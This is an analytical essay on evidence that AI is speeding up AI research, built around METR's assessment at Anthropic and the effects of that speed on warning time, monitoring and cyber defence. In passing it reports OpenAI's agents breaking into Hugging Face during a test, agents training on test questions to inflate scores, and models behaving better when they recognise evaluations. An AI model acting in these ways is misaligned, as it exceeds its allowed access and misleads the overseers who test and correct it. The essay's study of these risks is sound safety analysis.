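The labs' warnings come from senior people. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Clark are co-authors of Chan and colleagues' paper on how automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published a post about the growing dangers the same weekend OpenAI announced its research intern, and said he hoped the industry would slow down.

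Anthropic's main fear is that the occasional misalignment in today's models could be passed on to successor models and compound over generations until people lose control. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous if researchers don't share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

The labs defend their plans partly by arguing that automation will speed up safety research too. But if all research speeds up equally, a dangerous system could still arrive before the methods for controlling it. Suppose that without automation the system is ten years away and the control methods are twelve years away. If automation makes both kinds of research four times as fast, the system arrives after two and a half years and the control methods after three, so the gap shrinks from two years to six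 months but doesn't close. For the control methods to arrive in time, automation would have to make safety research at least 4.8 times as fast, or the lab would have to move people and computing power into it.

Automating AI research could easily speed up capabilities more than safety, since it is often harder to grade whether a model is safe than whether it is capable. OpenAI itself says it can't assume safety will keep pace. Using models for safety research also requires labs to trust them, but that research is supposed to establish whether they can be trusted.

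The labs' second answer is that people will stay in charge and stop if necessary. OpenAI says that having good reasons to automate research doesn't mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that whether it should depends on human control and informed democratic choices. Anthropic acknowledged in its share prospectus that letting AI systems design their next generations unsupervised would not be safe, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI*. Kavukcuoglu says that Google will also keep human oversight.

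OpenAI has acted on its promise at least once. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. A later restriction did less to slow research as a whole, though it may well have made the work safer. In August 2026, OpenAI required its researchers to run the Astra model only in more secure environments. The number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but researchers moved to other models, and this offset about 85% of the decline.

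Anthropic also argues that stopping alone would achieve little. Another lab, possibly a less cautious one, would take the lead, and the world would still lack a way to decide together what to do. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. This is a serious argument, but every lab can use it, including the least cautious, and it gives none of them a reason to slow down first. It also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic in the lead, which Anthropic is poorly placed to judge.

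Jacob Coxon, who left the company in September 2026, rejects the argument. "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI," he told AFP in an interview that The Standard published as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Coxon wants political action to slow all the companies down, which would remove much of the competitive problem.

### What 25 researchers said in private

Executives' public statements are a poor guide to what researchers believe. Field and colleagues' interviews from August and September 2025 are more useful because the participants were anonymous. Seven participants worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at them, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits.

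Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed identified the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, raised in 18 interviews, was essentially that it would amplify other dangers. "It just speeds up other threat models," said a scientist at a non-profit. In 17 interviews, researchers feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six raised concerns about the concentration of power.

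These worries did not depend on expecting an intelligence explosion. In 16 of the 25 interviews, researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, such as limited computing power. Since 20 of the 25 people rated the risk among the most severe, at least 11 of them must also have expressed such doubts.

The sample can't show how common these views are among AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 14% agreed to take part. The team found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops, some of them on self-improving models, and the other ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. People who already took the subject seriously were therefore more likely to be invited, and probably more likely to accept. Field and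 colleagues did look for people who disagreed, and they don't claim to have found a consensus.

The counts are also approximate. One author developed the categories alone, so nobody checked whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. Claude, Anthropic's own model, helped classify participants' positions for the paper's charts, including the chart of how seriously they took this risk. The interviews also predate nearly all of the 2026 evidence, which could have changed participants' minds in either direction.

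The clearest division was between researchers at labs and those at universities. Lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research and said that their leaders encouraged them to discuss the risks. Academics more often expected major obstacles, and one PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion could get someone "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab researchers said they had watched confident predictions of AI's limits fail year after year, while sceptics pointed out that labs answer to investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate. People who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave a university for a lab, which could explain part of the gap.

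### The charge that it sells shares

Even before Anthropic's share sale, some people suspected that investors were the real audience for labs' claims about automating AI research. Fortune (2025) reported that some people accused Altman of "shameless hype" when he published a post in June 2025 about AI helping to build better AI. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* is blunter about Anthropic, describing a "flywheel of marketing and FOMO that leads to an IPO" (FOMO is the fear of missing out, and an IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public).

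*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) was published two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. It calls the intelligence explosion "one of the promises of the AI boom", stressing the word "boom", and sets Anthropic's claims about its progress beside the $1.4 trillion valuation the company was seeking. Salvaggio's technical objection is that high scores on checkable tasks don't show that a model is gaining the other abilities it would need to improve itself, such as recognising that an approach has failed.

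Frontier labs have a commercial incentive to automate AI research, because investors would pay far more for a company that might soon do so than for one that sells a good coding assistant. Even a warning that a product is dangerous can work as advertising, because it implies that the product is powerful.

But many of the people giving the warnings probably mean them. Anthropic's leaders had worried publicly about uncontrolled AI for years before the share sale. Coxon, who is now one of the company's fiercest critics and has no reason to help it sell shares, says that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Field and colleagues' participants were anonymous, so they had little to gain from exaggerating, although those at labs may have owned shares. Promotion alone also doesn't easily explain why Google's safety report found no significant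 acceleration just as the company was launching the model.

Evidence from outside the labs is a better reply to Salvaggio than sincerity, since sincere people can be wrong. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio cites this report but calls it "commissioned by Anthropic" and points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR found most useful. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by a writer who works at OpenAI, mentions another objection, that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Still, METR's finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the speed-up is only a story for investors.

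Financial incentives may matter more as a reason for labs to automate research than as a reason to doubt that they are doing so. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, worries that being a public company will put Anthropic under more pressure to protect its lead, and so to develop AI more aggressively. An honest warning in a prospectus does not reduce that pressure.

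## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

By Anthropic's count, Claude writes most of the company's code and leads about a quarter of its AI research. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. These findings support the first two premises of the amplifier claim, that AI can do much of the work of AI research and that this speeds up progress. But the evidence comes from one company and mostly concerns tasks whose results are easy to check. Agents did poorly when independent researchers gave them open-ended research questions, and the best public models haven't been improving much faster than before.

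### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Hindustan Times reports Google's Sundar Pichai as saying that AI now influences almost all of Google's code. Both figures are self-reported, and they aren't comparable because "influences" could include an engineer accepting a suggested ending for a line.

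A lab can automate most of its coding without getting much faster. Suppose coding takes up a third of a research team's time, and AI does 80% of it instantly. The team still has to do a fifth of the coding and all of its other work, which together took 73% of its time before, so it gets only 1.36 times as much done.

The amount of code may be more informative. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used this increase to estimate the effect on a researcher's total output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In all of his economic models, coding agents alone more than double that output.

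A simplified version of the calculation shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Suppose code has a weight of one third in research output and everything else has a weight of two thirds. Multiplying code by eight while holding the rest fixed then doubles output (8^(1/3) = 2). But if AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and output rises by 59%. People also write more low-value programs when writing code takes almost no effort. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

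Anthropic's automation index, published in September 2026, covers more than coding. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and engineering Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic reported the figure itself and also used its own models to rate the work. A model might overrate work done by models like itself, but this bias would have to have grown over time to produce such a steep rise.

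Forecasting from these figures is hard. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead about half of the work by February 2027 and three quarters by August. If the share instead follows the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it will pass 90% by February. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and does nearly all of it by the end of that year. All of these forecasts assume the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work Claude already leads. That is doubtful, because labs presumably hand over the easiest work first.

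Anthropic also tests its models by having them speed up code that trains a small AI model. It reports that the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed to about 52 times in roughly a year. This is impressive progress on one well-defined engineering task, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its frontier models 52 times as fast. A gain that large is possible only if the starting code is very inefficient, and engineers have already spent years speeding up the code for frontier training runs.

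OpenAI also reports a less flattering result: humans intervened in more than half of its agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours. If the agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they finished fewer than 30% without help. This figure is also self-reported, but it is probably more trustworthy than most such figures because a lab has little reason to exaggerate how often its agents need help.

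### Two research projects that failed

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

The agents did all the engineering, but the two papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the problem probably isn't limited to Claude.

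This is some of the best evidence against the first premise, because it comes from outside the labs and covers scientists' work as well as engineers'. But there were only two projects, and agents that produced acceptable research 30% of the time would still fail at both about half the time (0.7² = 0.49). The authors may also have judged a rival version of their own project more strictly than another reviewer would have.

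A lab could also run the same project a hundred times and keep the best result. Chen and colleagues' agents succeeded in roughly this way, using a program to score each attempt. In open-ended research, somebody has to read the attempts and recognise the good one, which takes judgement that the agents seem to lack.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic let them see benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

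Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment but didn't pay for it. METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies have given it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

METR's main estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

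METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence. Most accepted that the pace on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but they wouldn't be surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times the old pace. They had initially thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Research gets harder as it advances and depends on growing computing power, so doubling the pace would probably require a huge increase in some other input.

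Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

The unreleased models matter because a single jump can look like a faster pace. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it put the long-run trend at about 13.6 AECI points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that trend. A lab that made one such jump but otherwise kept to its old pace would gain 19.4 points that year, 1.4 times the usual amount, and then slow down again. Mowshowitz says a jump at Mythos could explain the public models alone, but that the internal models rule this out. The 1.4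 figure is also just below METR's interval, which makes a single jump an unlikely but not absurd explanation.

METR's estimate could be too high for two other reasons. AECI is weighted towards tasks that are easy to grade, and METR is less sure about progress on messier work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. A gain of 26 points in a year is 1.9 times the normal pace if that pace is 13.6 points a year, but 1.5 times if it is 17. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

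### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. More compute makes models better, but Anthropic had been adding it for years, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth had also sped up around the same time.

This answers only part of the objection that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' abilities. Labs also use computing power for experiments and for serving customers, and more experiments could speed up research without any help from AI. METR lists such non-AI factors among the reasons it might be overestimating the acceleration.

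Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's best guess, which METR considers very uncertain, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast (80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72). If AI were responsible for only half of the increase, it would have made progress about 1.45 times as fast.

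Anthropic said in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This is compatible with METR's estimate that the pace has doubled, because METR compares the current pace with the past pace, and AI accounts for only part of the difference.

AI's contribution has probably grown over the year. METR thinks other causes played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025. Anthropic has said that the gains it could identify behind Mythos Preview came from human research done without significant help from the models of the time. It also said this was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would reveal its methods. If Anthropic is right, its researchers produced much of the first burst of progress, and AI became the main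 cause only later.

Nobody can check the 80% against a control group. A proper test would require some of the lab's research teams to work without AI for months while the others kept using it, and a company racing its competitors is unlikely to agree to that. METR relied on interviews, surveys and internal data instead, so the 80% is an informed judgement and a weaker result than the measured rise in AECI scores.

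METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, including limits on algorithms, data, and compute for training and experiments, and found no significant ones. But its staff changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they received more detailed information, and they say they aren't confident in their current view.

If there is no bottleneck, further progress in AI could speed up research even more, which METR considers a significant risk. Anthropic seems to expect this. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company announced on 10 November that it had met its safety policy's threshold for a doubled pace of progress, based on the models it expects to build rather than those it has. But comparing one year with the period before it can't show whether the pace has doubled once or will keep rising.

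### Why a twelvefold gain counts for little

Anthropic's staff believe AI helps them far more than METR's estimate suggests. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to the Indian Express, this is twice the gain staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and framing, citing its own research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

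It's unclear what "12 times as productive" means. If an analyst used to make two charts a day by hand and now has AI make 24, she might honestly say she is 12 times as productive, although the extra 22 may be nearly worthless.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter definition of the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic reported in the spring. Under this definition, AI makes staff four times as productive if the company would be equally happy to give up AI and instead have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. The speedup would apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as coding. According to the essay, a fourfold gain in this sense is very unlikely. A twelvefold gain would be even harder to believe, although the models are stronger now.

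METR (2026) tried to get better answers by asking 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the *value* of their work. The median answer was a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, according to METR's *Featured Research*. These answers are also self-reported, and METR gives reasons to doubt that even this gain is real. The workers were also using early-2026 tools, whereas Anthropic's staff have models that nobody else can use. But the gap between 2 and 12 is large enough to suggest that much of it comes from the difference in what people were asked.

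Even a real gain in productivity speeds up AI progress by a smaller factor. An earlier forum essay, *My picture of the present in AI*, estimated that AI had made engineering 1.6 times as fast but AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. In that estimate, the pace of progress rises roughly as productivity to the power of 0.3 (1.6^0.3 ≈ 1.15). By the same formula, a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress about 1.5 times as fast, and a twelvefold gain about 2.1 times.

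So the polls are consistent with METR's estimate but add little support for it, because any answer between about 6 and 20 would fit almost as well. METR says that its interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace.

### The evidence METR couldn't publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which depended on the removed material.

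Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says that revealing what drives the acceleration would give away trade secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The concern is reasonable, since faster progress elsewhere is one of the dangers at issue. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and McCandlish accepts that they make METR's work harder to check.

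METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Some of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's nor Anthropic's researchers are sure how to combine it. The report is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a published experiment. It is still worth much more than a company's statement about itself, because METR had no stake in the answer and reached a conclusion it hadn't expected.

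McCandlish says that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. He also promised a separate analysis from the company, which could supply some of the missing detail but would still be self-reported.

### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI's public index shows no doubling over the same period. The best public score rose from 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) to 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026), or about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. This fits Naam's view that no intelligence explosion is under way.

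The index did speed up earlier. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, around the time labs began developing reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. A separate trend for reasoning models best fits those three, with a one-off jump followed by improvement about two to three times as fast as that of other models.

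That earlier acceleration shows that AI isn't necessarily the cause when progress speeds up. The pace nearly doubled when AI was still of little use to researchers, apparently because people had found a better way to train models. A similar discovery at Anthropic in 2025 could have produced some of the acceleration that METR measured. However, METR can't simply have measured the earlier acceleration, because its baseline starts in March 2024 and so already includes most of the faster period.

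The steady public trend and Anthropic's doubling are compatible if Anthropic's best models are still unreleased. But release delays would hide only part of an acceleration across the industry. If every lab had gone from 15 points a year to 30 in October 2025 and released each model six months after finishing it, the best model released in September 2026 would date from March. The public score would then have risen by about 21 points over the previous year, reflecting seven months at the old pace and five at the new one. The actual rise was closer to 16.

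A better explanation may be that the two measures follow different companies. OpenAI made both GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so the best public score over that year mostly reflects OpenAI's progress. Anthropic could speed up a lot without changing that score until it released a model that took the lead.

Anthropic may also have been catching up. If a lab starts six points behind the leader and catches up in a year while the leader gains 15, the lab gains 21 points, or 1.4 times as much. The best score at any lab still rises by only 15. This explanation is less alarming, because a lab that is catching up can copy ideas that already work, and should slow down once it has to find new ones.

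Anthropic's unreleased models will help settle the question. If METR is right and Anthropic wasn't merely catching up, the best public score should start rising clearly faster than 14 to 16 points a year once models that strong are on sale. If the score stays on the old trend for another year, either the acceleration was temporary or AECI measures something the public index doesn't.

### Assistance and autonomy

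The figures also differ in who produced them and what kind of work they cover.

| Measurement | Result | Who produced the figure | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude | Over 80% of merged code | Anthropic, self-reported | Coding, with people still involved |
| Research that Claude leads | 26% | Anthropic, self-reported and rated by its own models | Supervised research and engineering |
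| Training-code task | About 3 times to about 52 times | Anthropic, self-reported | One checkable task |
| Tasks of four to eight hours | A person stepped in during over half of the successes | OpenAI, self-reported | Well-defined research tasks |
| Staff productivity | About 12 times | Anthropic staff, self-reported | Their own jobs |
| Pace of progress at Anthropic | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's internal data | Checkable tasks, including unreleased models |
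| Research projects | Authors rejected both | Kirgis and colleagues, independent | Open-ended research |
| Best public score | About 14 to 16 points a year | Epoch AI, independent | Checkable tasks, released models only |

If the 26% in the automation index measures working time and Claude's share takes people no time, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so research goes 1.35 times as fast. The real speedup from Claude's independent work must be smaller, because supervising it takes time. METR's estimates imply a speedup of about 1.7 times, so most of the gain would have to come from AI helping with projects that people still lead. Anthropic's staff told METR the same thing, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

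The second premise therefore doesn't depend on AI becoming an independent researcher. Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do all the engineering and still produce research that the experts rejected. But progress speeds up when a scientist in a lab supplies the judgement. She can give the same agents a good question, discard their bad results and run more experiments in a week than she once ran in a month.

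METR's doubling applies only to well-specified tasks, so it is more likely to extend to cyberattack than to practical work in a biology laboratory.

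## What would faster progress do to warning time and defences?

The fourth premise of the amplifier claim is that faster progress outruns the safeguards and defences that people would otherwise have time to build. Part of this follows from arithmetic, because the warning time before a model reaches a dangerous level is its distance from that level divided by the pace of progress.

Suppose the best models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index, roughly the current public trend, and the leading model is 5 points below the level at which it could do serious harm.

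| Pace | Points per year | Time to gain 5 points | Points gained in 11 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current trend | 15 | 4 months | 3.2 |
| Twice as fast | 30 | 2 months | 6.3 |
| Five times as fast | 75 | 24 days | 15.8 |

METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic. If the best model improved by 15 points a year, an assessment of that length could start when it was 5 points below the dangerous level and finish before any model reached that level. At twice the pace, a model would reach it in the ninth week. According to The Indian Express, one of Anthropic's models finished training in September or October, several weeks into the assessment. METR could still include that model because it had access throughout, whereas a test of one fixed model would have lacked that flexibility.

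The fivefold pace is hypothetical. METR found that the pace roughly doubled, and only on well-specified tasks. It also cautioned that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

The pace may also not stay steady. If each model helps to build the next one sooner, the time for checking shrinks with every generation. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* raises this worry about METR's findings. If the first gap between models is six months and each later gap is 20% shorter, the first three gaps are 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months, so a four-month safety check fits into the first two but not the third. Lermen expects AI research to go from human-level to strongly superhuman quickly for the same reason, which would leave little time to study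 one system and apply the lessons to its successor.

A lab can compensate by acting earlier. The margin it needs is

margin = pace × (time between tests + time to put safeguards in place)

If a lab tests every three months and needs two months to respond, it has to act when a model is still 6.25 points short of the dangerous level. If progress is twice as fast, the margin grows to 12.5 points. At five times the pace it is 31 points, more than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A threshold set that far below the dangerous level would apply to many harmless models, and the lab would be under pressure to ignore it.

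Nobody knows in advance at what score on a general index a particular danger begins, and progress is uneven. A single jump like Mythos Preview's, which was 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend, would use up a 5-point margin at once, even if average progress were slow.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's safety policy has two levels of dangerous capability, High and the more serious Critical. In cybersecurity, the company's first announcements of models at these levels came about seven months apart. When it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI judged the model to be below High but expected its models to cross that threshold "in the near future". On 5 February 2026, it announced the first launch that it was treating as High, in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, placed Astra at Critical. With the right tools and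 access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

The interval was just under seven months. The underlying abilities may have arrived closer together, because OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Astra must also have had its abilities before OpenAI finished measuring them. At its recent pace, the public index rises about nine points in seven months, so at twice that pace the same rise would take three and a half months. This is only one interval, between two thresholds that a single company set.

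The public had much less time to prepare. In early August, Help Net Security reported, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A hospital or power company that relied on these announcements had less than four weeks' warning before the release. However, OpenAI restricted what customers could do with Astra's cyber skills, so the release did not give everyone the full capability.

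### What a lab knows before anyone else

A lab can hold a dangerous capability for months before outsiders learn of it. One of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July 2026, and the public first read about it in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers models that existed on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Readers of the review learned this 16 weeks after 15 July.

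Publishing a report sooner doesn't solve the problem if it leaves out the lab's doubts. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than 2x. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version whose central estimate was just below 2x. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2x. Anyone planning from the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than Anthropic did.

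The same delay also hides more when progress is faster. If a lab keeps its best model to itself for four months, outsiders are 5 points behind when progress is 15 points a year and 10 points behind when it is 30.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger speed-up in researchers' work, because the computing power for experiments and training doesn't speed up with them. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, roughly estimates that the work would have to speed up tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every day outside the lab. METR's 11 weeks would then correspond to about two years of research inside the lab. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and METR considers the staff polls that agree with it very weak evidence. Even a threefold speed-up would be a serious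 problem for an outside tester or regulator who has to work with weaker public models.

Apart from the problem of secrecy, a model used internally can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as believing that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than they would have been as a product. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accordingly treats development and testing inside the lab as a source of risk.

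Holding a model back can also help if the lab gives defenders private access in the meantime. With a few months of access, they can look for flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally good model.

### The slow part of a defence

Faster progress would do less harm if defences arrived faster too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that the order in which AI gains abilities can matter a great deal. One example is AI that could forecast when and how someone might carry out a chemical, biological or nuclear attack. If such forecasting is easier to automate than help with the weapons themselves, automated research leaves the world better defended at any given level of threat, but if it is harder, the result may be worse than before.

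Their second concern is that the human part of a defence may not speed up at all. In an invented example, a dangerous capability is 12 months away, and the defence against it takes six months to develop and four to put in place, so it is ready two months early. If AI makes all research four times as fast but putting the defence in place still takes four months, the capability arrives after three months and the defence after five and a half. A research speedup of only 1.5 times is enough to erase the two-month lead, because both then arrive after eight months.

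If AI could also cut those last four months to one, the defence would be ready after two and a half months, just in time. Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is therefore over how far AI can shorten installation, manufacturing, review and lawmaking. Chan, Padarath and colleagues don't claim to know whether defences would keep up, but they propose measurements that would help to find out.

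They also consider a case in which attackers gain the advantage. Some scholars argue that nuclear weapons have kept the peace because their use would be catastrophic for everyone, though others dispute this. Such deterrence depends on knowing who attacked and on the attacker having something to lose. It might restrain a government, but it is hard to see how it would restrain an anonymous group or a misaligned model.

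### Safety research

Lermen gives the clearest case that automation will favour capabilities over safety. Capability research has scores that an automated researcher can try to raise. On the software-repair test SWE-bench Verified, the best public model solved roughly 20% of the problems at the test's release in 2024, and several models scored above 85% by early 2026. Alignment research mostly lacks such scores, because nobody has a good way to grade whether a model is free of deception or would accept correction. It also includes questions that are not about measurement, such as what a system should do when two people it answers to give conflicting orders.

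Lermen's claim that a model can't fake high performance is too strong. Agents in the post-training experiments described earlier trained on the test questions and got high scores without having the skill being tested. But that kind of failure becomes apparent when someone tries to use the model. A model that behaves well only because it recognises a test may give no sign of this until its behaviour has real consequences.

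Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests. In checks of Mythos Preview that Lermen cites, the model's output mentioned a possible evaluation in about 1% of transcripts. Probes, which read a network's internal activity, detected signs of such awareness in 29%. When Anthropic suppressed the corresponding internal signal, misaligned behaviour rose modestly, so the ordinary test had made the model look somewhat safer than it was.

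However, Anthropic's automated alignment researchers improved models on ten well-understood failures by working to raise measured scores. Part of safety research is therefore measurable, and that part can speed up as fast as any other engineering. Chan, Padarath and colleagues agree that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure, but they note that nobody has good data on whether AI helps safety teams less than other teams. Labs could collect that data. A stronger test would be whether automatically discovered safety methods still work on the next, more capable model in situations that the model can't distinguish from ordinary use.

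Human oversight, another safeguard, may not keep up with the volume of work. Lermen imagines 10,000 automated researchers, each producing about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per second, for a total of nearly a trillion a day. A thousand people reading full time can read roughly 100 million words a day, about one ten-thousandth of that output. Computing power is growing so fast that the fraction could fall below one millionth by 2030.

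This overstates the difficulty, since no manager reads everything their staff write. For common problems, the sample a reviewer needs depends on how often the problem occurs and hardly at all on the total amount of work. If one transcript in a thousand contains a given error, reading 3,000 random transcripts gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case, whether there are a million transcripts or a billion. But sampling is nearly useless against a single act of sabotage, so people would have to rely on AI monitors to find it. Lermen points out that alignment research has yet to produce a trustworthy monitor.

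Chan, Padarath and colleagues are more hopeful about monitoring. AI agents leave detailed logs of their work, and a company can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. Automating routine tasks could also give researchers more time for review. But they might spend that time making models more capable instead, and people who no longer do hands-on work gradually lose the knowledge they need to spot errors.

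### Software repair

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use almost the same tools. OpenAI argues that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. This is plausible because a software company has the source code, can test repairs freely and can get access to a restricted model first.

But Mythos Preview found serious flaws faster than people could fix them. If AI finds 1,000 flaws a month and maintainers can repair 300, the backlog grows by 700 a month, and anyone who stole the list could use it to break into systems. Models can also write many of the repairs, which would let maintainers fix more than 300 a month. But someone still has to check that each repair breaks nothing else, and then every user has to install it. A browser can update itself overnight, while a hospital scanner or factory controller may have to wait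 for scheduled maintenance.

Restricting access to a model is an imperfect way to favour defenders. According to Axios, OpenAI acknowledges that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will also prevent some legitimate work on closing security holes. The head start that restriction gives defenders also shrinks when progress speeds up. If attackers' models stay 10 points behind the best restricted model, defenders have an eight-month head start when models improve by 15 points a year, but only four months when they improve by 30.

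Whether faster progress makes software safer depends on two periods that both start when a model discovers a flaw: the time until most users have installed the repair, and the time until attackers can find and exploit the flaw themselves. If AI shortens the first at least as much as the second, software could become safer overall, although old equipment that nobody updates would remain exposed.

### Disease and medicine

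AI could speed up the design of vaccines and drugs, and the protein work described earlier is an early sign of this. Testing a vaccine on people is harder to speed up, because an immune response takes time to develop and some side effects appear late. Factories then have to produce the vaccine, so faster design alone would save little time.

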